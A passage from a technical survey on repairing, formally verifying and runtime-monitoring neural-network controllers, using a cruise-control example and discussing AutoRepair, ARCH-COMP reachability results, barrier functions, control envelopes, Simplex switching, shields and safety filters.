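In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers damaged a controller that had passed every test, so they knew that good values for the changed weights existed and that the rest of the network was sound. A wrong training objective is different because training fits every weight to it. If a cruise control learns to follow at 44 m when the requirement is 45 m, there is no small group of damaged weights to find. The results don't show that changing a few weights can correct such a network.

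The exceptions are six controllers in the Tactical study whose faults came from training. Lyu and colleagues repaired these as well as 12 artificially damaged controllers. To obtain the six, they tried different network sizes and training algorithms until they had, for each of six specifications, a network that failed some tests. These networks passed between 53 and 89 per cent of the tests before the repair and all of them afterwards. The search had to change more than a few weights, since it adjusted all the weights of every suspect neuron, and a neuron in these networks can have up to 30 inputs.

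This is better evidence than the injected faults, but six controllers are a small sample. The researchers attribute the faults to poor training rather than a wrong objective. A poor copy of a safe teacher is still close to a safe controller, but a network that has perfectly learned an unsafe reward may not be.

### AutoRepair: correcting the commands first

*AUTOREPAIR* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2023) corrects the commands in a failing run and then retrains the network on the corrected commands, instead of changing the weights directly. These commands are, in effect, the labels that a controller lacks.

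AutoRepair finds when the violation begins and ends, then searches for commands to replace part of the original sequence. The replacement must start no later than the violation and finish by the time the violation ends. AutoRepair reruns the simulation with these commands, leaving the original network in control before and after them. If the new run contains another violation, AutoRepair repeats the process. Once the whole run is safe, it adds the run's measurements and commands to the training data.

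The search has two aims, a high STL score and a small change to the original commands. These can conflict, as some possible corrections for the failing cruise-control run show (again ignoring the lag between command and braking):

| Correction | Score |
|---|---|
| None | −0.6 |
| Start braking 0.1 s earlier | 0.4 |
| Start braking 0.5 s earlier | 4.3 |
| Start at the same time but brake at 3 m/s² | 3.0 |

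The first correction changes a single command but leaves a margin of only 40 cm. A retrained network copies the commands only approximately, so its errors could easily use up that margin. A larger correction allows for some copying error.

The search also uses the lead car's future motion, which the network will not have in traffic. Half a second before the network started to brake, the lead car was less than 2 m/s slower than the ego car and might have stopped braking at any moment. If the training data contain corrected runs in which the car brakes at this point and ordinary runs in which it doesn't, the network is trained on two different commands for almost the same measurements and may learn a command in between. Engineers can reduce this problem by choosing corrections that would also be sensible if the lead car behaved differently.

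Lyu and colleagues report that AutoRepair significantly improved reliability on six industrial systems. Its simplest form retrains the same network on the enlarged data set with the same settings. They note that this sometimes produces a less robust controller, because the network's structure may not suit the new data, and suggest searching for a better structure instead.

### Causes instead of correlations

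SpectAcle and Tactical find weights and neurons that are more active in failing runs, but these may not cause the failures. Suppose the cruise control fails mostly when the lead car brakes hard. The weights that make the ego car brake will then be active in the failing runs, and they will look suspicious even if they work correctly and keep the violation from being worse. Weights can also cause a failure by having too little influence. In the failing example, the network commands zero acceleration for 1.3 seconds, and the weights that should have triggered the brakes may have had almost no influence then. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge this second problem and want future methods to consider inactive neurons too.

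Causal repair tries to change only what caused the violation. Lyu and colleagues cite a definition by Halpern and Pearl, under which an event must meet three conditions to be the cause of a violation. The event must come before the violation, the violation must not occur without the event if everything else is unchanged, and no part of the event may be enough by itself.

The correction that starts braking a tenth of a second earlier meets these conditions. It replaces one command, keeps the rest of the network's behaviour practically the same and removes the violation, so the zero command at that moment was a cause of the violation. If the car had ended up several metres too close, no single command would have been enough, and the engineers would have to test combinations. With 41 commands there are about two trillion combinations, each with many possible replacement values. AutoRepair's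 search is a practical approximation. It overrides the commands, checks whether the violation disappears and prefers small changes, but it doesn't guarantee the smallest possible correction.

Engineers can test weights in the same way, by changing one at a time and repeating the runs. For a network with 450 weights, five new values per weight and 100 tests, this takes 225,000 simulations, almost as many as a complete ContrRep search. SpectAcle ranks the weights using only 100 simulations, so it makes sense to run it first and test only the highest-ranked weights for causation. *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* (Sun and colleagues, 2022) brought causal analysis to neural-network repair, but Lyu and colleagues group it with the methods that don't use system-level specifications.

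### Keeping what already works

ContrRep's score gives every test equal weight, so a candidate that repairs 24 tests and breaks 13 counts as an improvement of 11. But if the repaired runs had missed the safe distance by 10 cm and the broken ones now end in a collision, the controller has become more dangerous. Lyu and colleagues accept broken tests in ContrRep, but they note that some users will not, and they plan a version that preserves working behaviour.

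The simplest way to protect this behaviour is to reject every candidate that breaks a passing test. The search then has fewer ways to improve and may get stuck, particularly in a system like the fuel control, where repairs often had side effects. A less strict rule could give each broken test a penalty equal to several repaired ones, but this weight is hard to choose, as it is with reward functions. A rule could also use the scores. If it requires each passing run to keep at least half its margin, it rejects a candidate that lowers a score from 5 to 0.1. For image classifiers, Tokui and colleagues' tool NeuRecover uses the network's training history to limit regressions.

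Any such rule protects only the runs in the test suite. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a repair has broken less than 1 per cent of previously safe situations, engineers need about 300 new tests that the old controller passes, and the repaired controller must pass all of them.

### When to retrain instead

After retraining a network or changing only some of its weights, engineers have to repeat the search for violations, ideally with new starting points as well as the old counterexamples. Retraining changes every weight, so it can correct some failures and introduce others, which is the main argument against it. Changing only ten weights doesn't reduce the testing needed, because each of them can affect every command the network issues.

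Weight repair is most promising when a controller fails in few situations, the objective is basically right, and the original training is expensive or impossible to repeat. The network also has to be small. The largest network in these studies had 1,800 weights, while networks that process camera images can have millions and take much longer to simulate.

Retraining is the better choice when the network lacks information it needs. For instance, the network in MathWorks' reinforcement learning demonstration doesn't receive the gap to the lead car, so no choice of weights can make it respond to a shrinking gap before the car is too close. The engineers have to add the gap to the inputs and train a new network.

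The same is true when the objective is wrong. If following too closely earns a higher reward, the engineers should change the reward or train on the specification itself. Otherwise, retraining will bring the fault back even after a repair has removed it.

When the training data leave out some situations, adding data that cover them is usually more direct than changing the weights. The driving patterns used to train the imitation networks included no lead car that braked harder than 1 m/s². A search over ten weights might improve the response to a few hard-braking tests, but the teacher can supply thousands of examples with less computation than 250,000 simulations require. If the teacher fails in these situations, AutoRepair's corrected runs can replace its examples.

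## Proving that the network and the plant together meet the specification

Even if a search finds no violation, or a repaired network passes all its tests, the system may still violate the specification in runs nobody simulated. A proof covers every run from a stated set of starting states, provided the mathematical model of the plant is right. Proofs for neural controllers work for small networks and usually cover a few seconds of operation, although some methods can cover unlimited time.

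### A true statement about the network is not enough

A static property concerns only the network's outputs for given inputs, so proving one usually doesn't show whether the closed loop is safe. For instance, the network from the falsification example always brakes at 2 m/s² when the gap is below 48 m and the lead car is slower, but whether the car it controls keeps a safe distance depends on how hard the lead car brakes.

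Tools that verify only the network can't simply include the plant. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) explains that many of these tools work with piecewise-linear constraints, which don't capture the dynamics of most plants. Engineers could train a second network to imitate the plant, but it is unclear what a proof about the second network would imply for the plant itself.

Researchers also hold separate competitions for the two problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) summarises the competition for networks in isolation, while ARCH-COMP has a category for neural controllers in a closed loop.

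### Enclosing every possible run

Reachability analysis is the most common way to prove something about the closed loop. The exact set of reachable states is usually too complicated to compute, so tools compute a larger set with a simpler shape, called an enclosure. If the enclosure contains no unsafe state, the system can't reach one. For the cruise control, the steps are:

1. Enclose the starting states, for example every gap from 79 to 100 m and every ego speed from 30 to 30.2 m/s.
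2. Calculate bounds on the network's command for all measurements in this set.
3. Advance the plant by 0.1 s from every state in the set, with every command within the bounds. This gives a new set that contains every state the car can be in by then. The tool also encloses the states in between.
4. Check whether any of these states violates the specification.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new set until the end of the period.

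In step 2, the tool computes bounds on the network's outputs layer by layer. Suppose a neuron outputs 2a − b, or zero if that is negative. If a is between 1 and 2 and b is between 0 and 3, then 2a − b is between −1 and 4, so the output is between 0 and 4. The tool uses these bounds to compute the next layer's, and the last layer gives bounds on the acceleration. Exact bounds can take far too long to compute, because each such neuron can be on (positive) or off (zero), and the number of combinations doubles with every neuron. Tools therefore compute bounds that are somewhat too wide.

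If the enclosure contains an unsafe state, the system may be able to reach it, or the enclosure may be too large. Tools also simulate individual runs to look for a real violation. If they find neither a violation nor a proof, the result is "unknown".

### Why the enclosure grows

Suppose a network commands an acceleration of 0.5 × (25 − v), which steers the car towards 25 m/s, and the starting speed is between 24.9 and 25.1 m/s. The command is then between −0.05 and 0.05 m/s². A tool that stores only these two ranges has to allow for the fastest car speeding up and the slowest one braking, although the network would do the opposite. The enclosure therefore grows while the actual range shrinks:

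| Time | Actual speeds (m/s) | Enclosure (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 25 ± 0.1 | 25 ± 0.1 |
| 0.1 s | 25 ± 0.095 | 25 ± 0.105 |
| 1 s | 25 ± 0.06 | 25 ± 0.16 |
| 5 s | 25 ± 0.008 | 25 ± 1.15 |

Better tools also store how the command depends on the speed. If a tool records that the command equals 0.5 × (25 − v) to within 0.02 m/s², the enclosure after five seconds is only ± 0.045 m/s. Some error always remains, because a real network isn't exactly linear over the whole set. Tools can reduce the error by splitting the starting set into smaller boxes and analysing each one, but this multiplies the computation.

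The proof holds only for the period calculated, which is five seconds for fifty steps of 0.1 s. As long as the plant's equations don't change, the proof would cover unlimited time if a later enclosure fitted completely inside an earlier one, but this can't happen if the enclosures keep growing.

### The 2026 competition

The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* compares four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, on 12 systems. The networks have at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers, 12 inputs and six outputs (not counting the collision-avoidance networks, whose nine outputs amount to a single advisory). These are some of the results:

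| System | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 s | all four tools prove it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Cart on a spring | 20 s | three tools prove it, in 3 to 66 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 1 s | CROWN-Reach proves it in 67 s, JuliaReach in 14 minutes; CORA gives no answer |
| Quadrotor | 5 s | CORA proves it in 33 s, CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes |
| Cart with a pole | 10 s | CORA proves it in 227 s, for a smaller starting set |
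| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | no tool proves it for the full starting set |
| Airplane | 2 s | three tools find a violation |

The cruise control uses the same safe distance as the running example and a network with five layers of 20 neurons. The ego car starts at about 30 m/s, at least 79 m behind a slightly faster lead car, which then brakes at 2 m/s². This is an easy test, because by a rough calculation a controller that held its speed would still have about 15 m to spare after five seconds. The proof therefore rules out serious errors by the network in this situation, but doesn't show that it handles emergencies well.

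The number of commands seems to matter more than the length of the period. The controller for the cart on a spring issues only 20 commands in 20 seconds, while the one for the cart with a pole issues 500 in ten seconds. CORA could handle the cart with a pole only when the range of each of the four starting values was reduced to 40 per cent of its original size, which leaves about 2.6 per cent of the original set. The running specification for the cruise control, 50 seconds at ten commands a second, also involves 500 commands.

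JuliaReach's proof for the quadrotor covers a starting set a hundred times narrower than the original in each of six dimensions, or a trillionth of its volume. Simulations look safe for the whole original set, so the enclosure is probably too imprecise to prove the rest.

For the spacecraft, the report attributes the failed proof to the specification, a non-linear speed limit that depends on the distance to the target. Another likely reason is that the fastest permitted starting state is within 2 per cent of the limit, so even a slight overestimate makes the proof fail. JuliaReach proved safety after halving the range of starting velocities.

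The verdicts are practically the same as in 2025, although JuliaReach, which needed 40 minutes for the double pendulum that year, has become faster. Holzinger and Ladner (2026), in *ARCH-COMP'26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*, judged the results of all four tools repeatable. This means the software produces the same results when someone else runs it, but it could still contain errors.

### Barrier functions

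A barrier function can prove safety for unlimited time without following the system step by step. It assigns a number h to every state and has to meet three conditions:

1. In every starting state, h is at least zero.
2. In every unsafe state, h is negative.
3. Wherever h is exactly zero, it is increasing.

The system can't get from a starting state to an unsafe one, because h would have to go from zero to a negative value, and h increases wherever it is zero.

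If speeds above 30 m/s are unsafe, we can use the function h = 27 − v to prove that the network that brings the car towards 25 m/s is safe. For starting speeds of 24.9 to 25.1 m/s, h is at least 1.9, and for unsafe speeds it is below −3. At 27 m/s, h is zero and the network brakes at 1 m/s², so h rises by 1 per second. The car therefore never exceeds 27 m/s, however long it drives, whereas the calculation with simple ranges couldn't have shown this for even a minute.

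A function for the gap is harder to find because it has to account for both the gap and the speeds. Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, learn candidate functions from simulations. (They define the function with the opposite sign.) Their example is a car that drives at constant speed and should follow a straight path. Its state is the distance e from the path and the angle error θ, and a network with one hidden layer steers it.

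They look for a function W that is positive and keeps falling as the car drives, and start from a template such as

W = a e² + b e θ + c θ²

Each pair of successive states in a simulation then gives a condition on a, b and c. If the car goes from e = 2 and θ = 0 to e = 1 and θ = −0.5, W has to fall, so 4a must be greater than a − 0.5b + 0.25c. Each condition is linear in a, b and c, so linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find values that meet thousands of them at once.

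The simulations cover only some of the states, so the solver dReal then searches for any state outside the starting set where W does not fall fast enough. If it finds such a counterexample, the researchers simulate a run from there, add the new conditions and recalculate W. Once dReal confirms that none exists, they choose a level ℓ such that W is at most ℓ in all starting states and greater than ℓ in all unsafe ones. Two more checks with the solver confirm this, and h = ℓ − W is the barrier function.

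Tuncali and colleagues used this method to prove that a simulated car never leaves a safe region around its path, and they report that the method can handle networks with a thousand neurons. But the car model has only two state variables. The method can also end without a result, either because no function of the chosen form fits or because the search takes too many rounds, even though the system may still be safe.

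### Proving a safe envelope once

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) completes most of the safety proof without the network. It starts with a control envelope, a rule that defines which commands are allowed in each state. It proves that any controller that obeys the rule is safe, then checks that the network obeys it.

The envelope proof uses differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that can contain differential equations. In simplified form, the statement for a cruise control is

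safe start → [(controller; plant)*] gap > 0

The square brackets mean "after every possible run of the program inside". The star means any number of repetitions, so the statement covers drives of any length.

The proof needs an invariant, a condition that is true at the start, stays true in every control cycle and implies the requirement. In this model the lead car drives at constant speed and the requirement is only to avoid a collision. If c is the speed at which the ego car approaches the lead car and b is its maximum braking deceleration, the invariant is that the gap is greater than zero and at least c²/(2b), so the car can always brake in time. For b = 3 m/s² and c = 10 m/s, the gap has to be at least 16.7 m.

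The envelope allows a command if the invariant will still be true at the end of the cycle. With a cycle of 0.1 s, no actuator lag and a closing speed of 10 m/s, this gives:

| Gap | Allowed acceleration |
|---|---|
| 20 m | −3 to 2 m/s² |
| 17.5 m | −3 to −0.5 m/s² |
| 16.7 m | −3 to −2.9 m/s² |

At 20 m the network may do what it likes, including accelerate, because it can still brake in the next cycle.

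An engineer proves the envelope safe with the theorem prover KeYmaera X, and another program derives an exact formula for the allowed commands. The last step is to prove that the network's command satisfies this formula in every state that meets the invariant. This proof concerns only the network, but it is enough to show that the whole system is safe because the formula comes from a proof about the closed loop. After retraining, only this last step has to be repeated.

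The formula contains squared terms and many alternatives, which ordinary network verifiers can't handle. Teuber and colleagues' tool, N3V, replaces the squared terms with linear bounds and splits the problem into linear ones that an existing verifier can solve. The bounds can produce false counterexamples. But because each neuron in these networks is either on or off, the network is exactly linear in a region around each counterexample, and a solver can check the original formula there without analyzing the whole network.

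The system may still meet its requirement if the network leaves the envelope, because the envelope may be stricter than necessary or the network's later outputs may correct the deviation.

### Cars, aircraft and an airship

For the cruise control, Teuber and colleagues trained two networks, one with two layers of 64 neurons and one with four. The larger one gave unsafe commands for about 3 per cent of its inputs, and some of these commands led to a crash in simulation. Each analysis took between 47 seconds and five minutes.

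They also tried tools from ARCH-COMP 2022 on 0.009 per cent of the states. Only one tool produced a proof, which took 711 seconds and covered a tenth of a second of driving. The tools did much better in the competition, where the starting states are less demanding, so such comparisons depend heavily on the choice of problem.

The model is also unrealistic for a car, because it allows relative accelerations of up to 100 in either direction. If the unit is m/s², this is about ten times the acceleration of gravity.

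The main case study is an aircraft collision avoidance system. It uses a separate network for each previous advisory, such as "do not climb", and each network has six layers of 45 neurons. Teuber and colleagues analysed eight of them for the case where the other aircraft flies level. They proved the networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" safe in about 20 minutes each. The other six were unsafe, and for each of these N3V listed between about 5,000 and 49,000 regions with counterexamples in roughly four to five and a half hours. In one case, the system had advised the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more and then to descend at that rate, and the two aircraft came dangerously close six seconds later.

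The network in the third study was trained to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. It flew 30,000 time steps without a crash, but the analysis found potentially unsafe commands in large parts of the input space. The gusts in training and testing were random, and the sequences that made these commands dangerous almost never occurred. A proof assumes worst-case wind, so it includes these sequences however rare they are.

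The largest networks in these studies had 270 neurons. Each proof covers the network's full range of inputs, which is harder than showing that its output is stable around a single input.

### Rounding errors

Proofs with N3V assume that the network computes exactly, but a computer rounds its results. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, show that even tiny rounding errors can invalidate a proof.

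Their simplest example is a robot that can only drive towards a wall or stand still. The envelope allows any speed that doesn't take it past the wall within one cycle. Once the robot touches the wall, the only safe speed is zero, and any upward rounding error causes a collision. Changing the network can't solve this, because the envelope leaves no room for error. If the robot can also drive backwards, it can keep some distance from the wall and correct for the errors.

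The cruise-control envelope from 2024 had the same weakness. If the gap is 16.67 m at a closing speed of 10 m/s, the car has to brake at exactly 3 m/s². Braking at 2.999 m/s² violates the invariant, and the proof no longer applies. Teuber and colleagues describe the problem as a game in which the controller chooses a command and an opponent then changes it by up to a fixed amount. An envelope is robust if the controller always has a choice that keeps the system safe.

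They revised the cruise-control envelope and proved the new version safe and robust. They then verified a network for errors of up to 1.0 in the acceleration, or 1 per cent of the maximum if the limit is still 100. The verification took 9.3 minutes, compared with two minutes without errors. Another program then chose the number of bits for each variable so that the total rounding error stayed within the bound. The cruise control needed 31 or 32 bits per variable.

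The two aircraft networks that were safe in exact arithmetic stayed safe with small errors, though they needed 42 bits if all variables had the same precision. The method can also include sensor and actuator errors if engineers know an upper limit for them.

### Training a network that is easier to prove safe

In all these methods, the network comes first and the proof afterwards. Some training methods take the proof into account from the start.

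One of them trains on sets of states. At each step, the algorithm calculates the network's outputs for a small set of inputs instead of a single one, and adjusts the weights for the whole set. This favours networks whose output varies little within such a set, which keeps the enclosures small. ARCH-COMP includes two networks of the same size that steer a robot around an obstacle, one with standard training and one with training on sets. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* gives these times for the proofs:

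| Tool | Standard training | Training on sets |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s | 22 s |
| JuliaReach | no proof | 7.6 s |

Engineers can also train the network on the counterexamples that a verifier returns. Teuber and colleagues started about 13 per cent of the new training runs for their larger cruise-control network in the regions that N3V had marked unsafe. After two rounds, the network was safe except at relative distances below 0.08, where a simple emergency brake can take over. Unlike counterexamples from a falsification search, these regions cover every unsafe input, so engineers know when they have finished retraining.

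Projection keeps the controller safe throughout training. After each improvement, the algorithm replaces the new controller with the most similar one that meets the safety conditions. For example, at a gap of 17.5 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s, it would change a command of zero to −0.5 m/s². Finding the nearest safe set of weights for a whole network is difficult, so some methods project onto simpler controllers, such as those made of a few linear pieces, for which a verifier can produce a proof quickly. The result may perform worse than an unrestricted network. A class of controllers that is too simple may also contain no safe one, as Ferlez and Shoukry warned about network size.

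BarrierNet makes the projection part of the network. Its last layer takes the command that the earlier layers propose and solves a small optimisation problem to find the nearest command that meets a barrier condition. For the cruise control, the condition could be that the safety margin shrinks at a rate of no more than k times its current size. Suppose the ego car drives at 25 m/s, the lead car drives at 20 m/s and the margin is 5 m. If the ego car accelerates at u m/s², the margin shrinks at 5 + 1.4u m/s. For k = 0.5, the margin may shrink at no more than 2.5 m/s, so the layer changes a proposed command of zero to about −1.8 m/s². For k = 1, it leaves the command unchanged.

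The training algorithm can calculate gradients through this layer, so it can adjust k along with the other weights, and the car learns how cautious it has to be in different situations. The same condition could correct the commands of an already trained network, but that network would not have learned to work with the corrections.

The guarantee fails if no possible command meets the condition. If the lead car in the example drives at only 10 m/s, the layer would have to command an acceleration of −8.9 m/s², but the car can brake at no more than 3 m/s². Engineers therefore also have to prove that the car never gets into such a state, for example with an invariant like the one for the control envelope.

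### What the proofs assume

Every proof of this kind assumes that the plant follows the equations in the model. Suppose an engineer has proved the cruise-control envelope for brakes that achieve 3 m/s², but the car's brakes are worn and achieve only 2.5 m/s². According to the proof, a car closing at 10 m/s with a gap of 17 m is safe. With the worn brakes, it hits the lead car at almost 4 m/s even if it brakes fully from that moment.

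The models also limit how the surroundings can behave. The lead car brakes at 2 m/s² in the ARCH-COMP benchmark and doesn't brake at all in Teuber and colleagues' model. One of the ARCH-COMP vehicles has an unknown disturbance in its acceleration, but it is at most 0.0001. For the collision avoidance system, Teuber and colleagues also tested cases where the other aircraft climbed or descended, and found counterexamples even for the two networks that were safe when it flew level.

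People can be part of the plant too. In the ARCH-COMP version of the collision avoidance system, the pilot can follow an advisory with different accelerations. The tools check only the cases where the pilot always picks the middle value or always picks the worst one, not every possible combination. For one starting climb rate, CORA and CROWN-Reach prove the system safe with the middle value and find a violation with the worst.

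The ARCH-COMP tools also assume that the controller receives the exact state of the plant. Engineers can add a measurement error to the model if they know its limits. Such limits are hard to justify for a network that processes camera images, because failing to detect one car can change the measured gap by 100 m.

How often the controller updates its command can also affect whether the system meets its specification. One ARCH-COMP benchmark is a pendulum whose controller issues a command every 0.05 s. Three tools prove that it meets its specification. The fourth, immrax, models the network as updating its command continuously, and finds a run in which the pendulum reaches the required range too late. Running the same network more often on a faster computer could therefore make the system violate its specification.

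Even the proof software can differ from the software in the vehicle. Tuncali and colleagues note that their simulator and solver may calculate exponential functions slightly differently. They assume that the vehicle uses exactly the same functions and weights as the solver.

These examples compare one model with another, so they show that the verdicts are sensitive to the assumptions, but not how often the assumptions are wrong in real vehicles. Engineers can measure how much a plant varies and prove safety for the whole range. If the cruise control must be safe with brakes that achieve anything from 2.5 to 3 m/s², the smallest allowed gap at a closing speed of 10 m/s rises from 16.7 to 20 m.

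## Checking and overriding the network during operation

If a network is too large to verify, engineers can check its commands while the system runs and replace any that could lead to a violation. A small program called a monitor does the checking. Engineers then need to verify only the monitor and the source of the replacement commands, and both can be much simpler than the network. The three main designs differ in how they deal with an unsafe command.

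### Switching to a fallback controller

Sha and colleagues proposed the Simplex architecture in 1994 for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems. It combines an untrusted controller, such as a neural network, with a simple fallback controller and a monitor that switches between them.

The monitor has to switch while the fallback controller can still keep the system safe. In the cruise control, the fallback could be to brake at 3 m/s² until the speeds match. Let h be the safety margin, the gap minus 10 minus 1.4 times the ego car's speed, and let c be the speed at which the ego car is closing in. Full braking lowers the required distance by 4.2 m every second, so the margin shrinks only while c is above 4.2 m/s. If the lead car holds its speed and the brakes respond at once, the margin shrinks by a total of

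(c − 4.2)² / 6

metres. This is 0.1 m at a closing speed of 5 m/s and 19.4 m at 15 m/s. A state is recoverable if h is at least this large.

Suppose the ego car drives at 25 m/s, the lead car at 20 m/s, and the gap is 45.7 m, which leaves a margin of 0.7 m. If the network commands an acceleration of 2 m/s², the margin will be negative a tenth of a second later. The monitor therefore switches to the fallback, which brakes at 3 m/s². This braking is more than necessary, because the state would have stayed recoverable with zero acceleration for that step.

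The monitor does not depend on how the network works, and it can also handle late commands. In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) run the network under Linux and the safety functions in a separate virtual machine on the same chip. If Linux misses a deadline, the monitor switches to the fallback.

### Removing unsafe actions

A shield removes unsafe actions before the network selects one, and the network then picks the action it rates highest among the rest. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues call this preemptive shielding in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022). If the cruise control could command only whole-number accelerations from −3 to 2 m/s², a shield in the same situation would remove 1 and 2 and leave the other four.

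*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) notes that engineers build shields from a simplified model with finitely many states. For the car, the engineers would divide the gaps and speeds into cells and treat every state in a cell like the worst one. With cells one metre wide, a gap of 45.7 m counts as 45 m, which is no longer recoverable, so the shield has to act earlier.

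### Making the smallest necessary change

A safety filter replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. BarrierNet does this inside the network, but a separate filter can apply the same barrier condition to any controller. For the cruise control with k = 0.5, the condition is

dh/dt ≥ −0.5 h

With a gap of 48 m, an ego speed of 25 m/s and a lead speed of 20 m/s, h is 3 m, and for an acceleration of u the condition becomes

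−5 − 1.4 u ≥ −1.5

so u may be at most −2.5 m/s². If the network commands −1, the filter changes it to −2.5, but it leaves a command of −2.8 unchanged. As long as the filter can enforce the condition, the margin keeps at least 37 per cent of its size over any two seconds and never reaches zero. At this gap, a Simplex monitor or a shield would leave the network alone, because full braking would cost only 0.1 m of margin. The filter intervenes earlier but more gently.

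If the lead car is driving at 10 m/s instead, the limit is about −9.6 m/s², but this controller can command only −3 m/s², so the filter has to act earlier. At these speeds, full braking keeps the car within the specification only if braking starts at a gap of at least 64.4 m, or about 71 m with the actuators' half-second lag.

If the lag is ignored, this filter requires full braking from a gap of 66.6 m, which is just early enough. But if the ego car is driving at 30 m/s, the filter requires full braking only once the margin has fallen to 31.6 m, and the car needs 41.6 m. Engineers could make the filter act sooner by replacing the factor 0.5 with 0.2, but it would then also brake when there is no danger. For example, at a margin of 10 m and a closing speed of 5 m/s, the limit would be −2.1 m/s² instead of zero. It is better to subtract the loss under full braking, (c − 4.2)²/6, from h whenever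 c is above 4.2, so that the barrier function accounts for the limits of the brakes.

Other filters don't need an explicit barrier function. A predictive filter uses a model of the plant to look for a safe sequence of commands over the next few steps. A reachability-based filter uses the largest possible safe set, which engineers compute in advance.

| Design | Suits | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
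| Simplex | any network, if a trusted fallback exists | abrupt changes of command |
| Shield | networks that choose from a list of actions | the number of cells grows quickly with the number of state variables |
| Filter | continuous commands and smooth control | needs a good model, and there may be no safe command left |

A filter is the natural choice for the cruise control because the command is continuous and passengers notice sudden braking. Engineers can still add a Simplex switch in case the network's software fails.

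### How the monitor decides in time

Hamilton and colleagues distinguish two ways to test whether a state is recoverable. An explicit monitor checks whether the state is in a set that engineers worked out beforehand, such as the set given by the formula for full braking. An implicit monitor simulates the fallback controller from the state that the network's command would lead to. The simulation takes more computing time but doesn't require a formula.

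The simulation must cover a long enough period. Suppose a car under cruise control is closing in on the car ahead at 15 m/s with a margin of 17 m. After two seconds of full braking, the margin is still 1.4 m, but after 3.6 seconds, the car is 2.4 m too close. A monitor that simulates only two seconds would miss this violation.

The monitor also needs an assumption about how the lead car will move. If it always allows for an emergency stop at 8 m/s², then at 25 m/s it has to override the network whenever the gap is below 65 m, although the specification requires only 45 m. Nearly all of these interventions would be false alarms. A monitor designed for a lead car that holds its speed will react too late to a real emergency stop.

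Sensor errors also make the monitor more cautious. In the filter example with the lead car at 20 m/s, the errors from the contract example (1 m for the gap and 0.5 m/s for the speed) mean the true margin could be 1.3 m instead of 3 m. The limit then becomes about −3.5 m/s² instead of −2.5 m/s². The car can't brake that hard, so the filter has to start earlier to allow for the error.

Even with perfect sensors, a monitor that checks only the current state can react one step too late, because a single bad command may take the system out of the recoverable region. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor should therefore predict the next state. They left the prediction out because computing time was limited and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious, and they report that leaving it out caused no problem in their tests.

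The monitor can also switch too often if it returns control to the network as soon as the state is recoverable, because the network may immediately cause another intervention. In their pendulum experiment, Nesti and colleagues calculate an index that is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated region. The monitor switches to the fallback at 1 but doesn't return control to the network until the index is below 0.1.

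*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes another approach to needless interventions. It trains the filter itself, with a penalty for violations and a bonus whenever the filter leaves the command almost unchanged. The reward is again a weighted sum, so a filter trained this way could allow a rare violation in return for fewer interventions, and it therefore needs a separate proof of safety.

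### Switching among several controllers

The fallback doesn't have to be a worse controller reserved for emergencies. Song and colleagues had used test results to support switching between controllers depending on the situation. Wang, Huang and Zhu (2020), in *Energy-Efficient Control Adaptation with Safety Guarantees for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, add a proof of safety. For each controller, they compute an invariant set, which is a set of safe states that the system never leaves under that controller if disturbances stay within a stated range. The system stays safe as long as it always uses a controller whose set contains the current state.

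A second network learns to choose controllers that save energy. If the current state is outside the chosen controller's set, a guard replaces that controller with a randomly selected safe one.

One of their two test systems was a cruise control with a conventional controller and a neural one. The lead car's speed varied randomly by up to 10 per cent around 40, and the ego car had to keep a distance between 120 and 180 (the units are not stated). They simulated 500 starting states for 100 steps each:

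| Controller | Safe runs | Energy used |
|---|---|---|
| Learned switching with guard | 100% | 836 |
| Conventional only | 97.4% | 855 |
| Neural only | 99.0% | 998 |
| Random switching | 99.6% | 1,086 |

The starting states came from the union of the two invariant sets, so some lay outside each controller's own set, which gave switching an advantage. Random switching without a guard failed in only two runs, so the test alone provides little evidence about the guard, and the guarantee depends on the proof. The learned switching also stayed safe in every cruise-control run without the guard, and it stayed safe when the disturbance was twice as large as the proof assumes. With four times the disturbance, it failed in some runs, but fewer than the other methods.

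The method is hard to apply to systems with many state variables. Even for the other test system, an oscillator with two variables, computing the invariant set of one neural controller took about two hours.

### Adding a new limit to a finished policy

Filters can also enforce a requirement added after the network was trained. Fawn and Scheutz (2025), in *Achieving Safe Control Online through Integration of Harmonic Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, show this with a robot arm that learned to move across an empty table and then has to avoid obstacles.

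One program turns a signal temporal logic (STL) formula into a goal region and unsafe regions on a grid. It then computes a function V that is 0 at the goal, 1 in the unsafe regions, and varies smoothly in between. For each velocity that the network commands, a filter checks whether V would fall at a rate of at least k times its current value. If not, the filter substitutes the nearest velocity that meets this condition.

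For example, suppose V is 0.6, k is 0.5 per second, and V rises by 2 per metre towards an obstacle. V must fall by at least 0.3 per second, so the arm must move away from the obstacle at 0.15 m/s or more. If the network commands 0.1 m/s towards the obstacle, the filter reverses the motion. But the filter would also move an arm that the network had commanded to stay still, even in a safe place, because the condition requires continual progress towards the goal.

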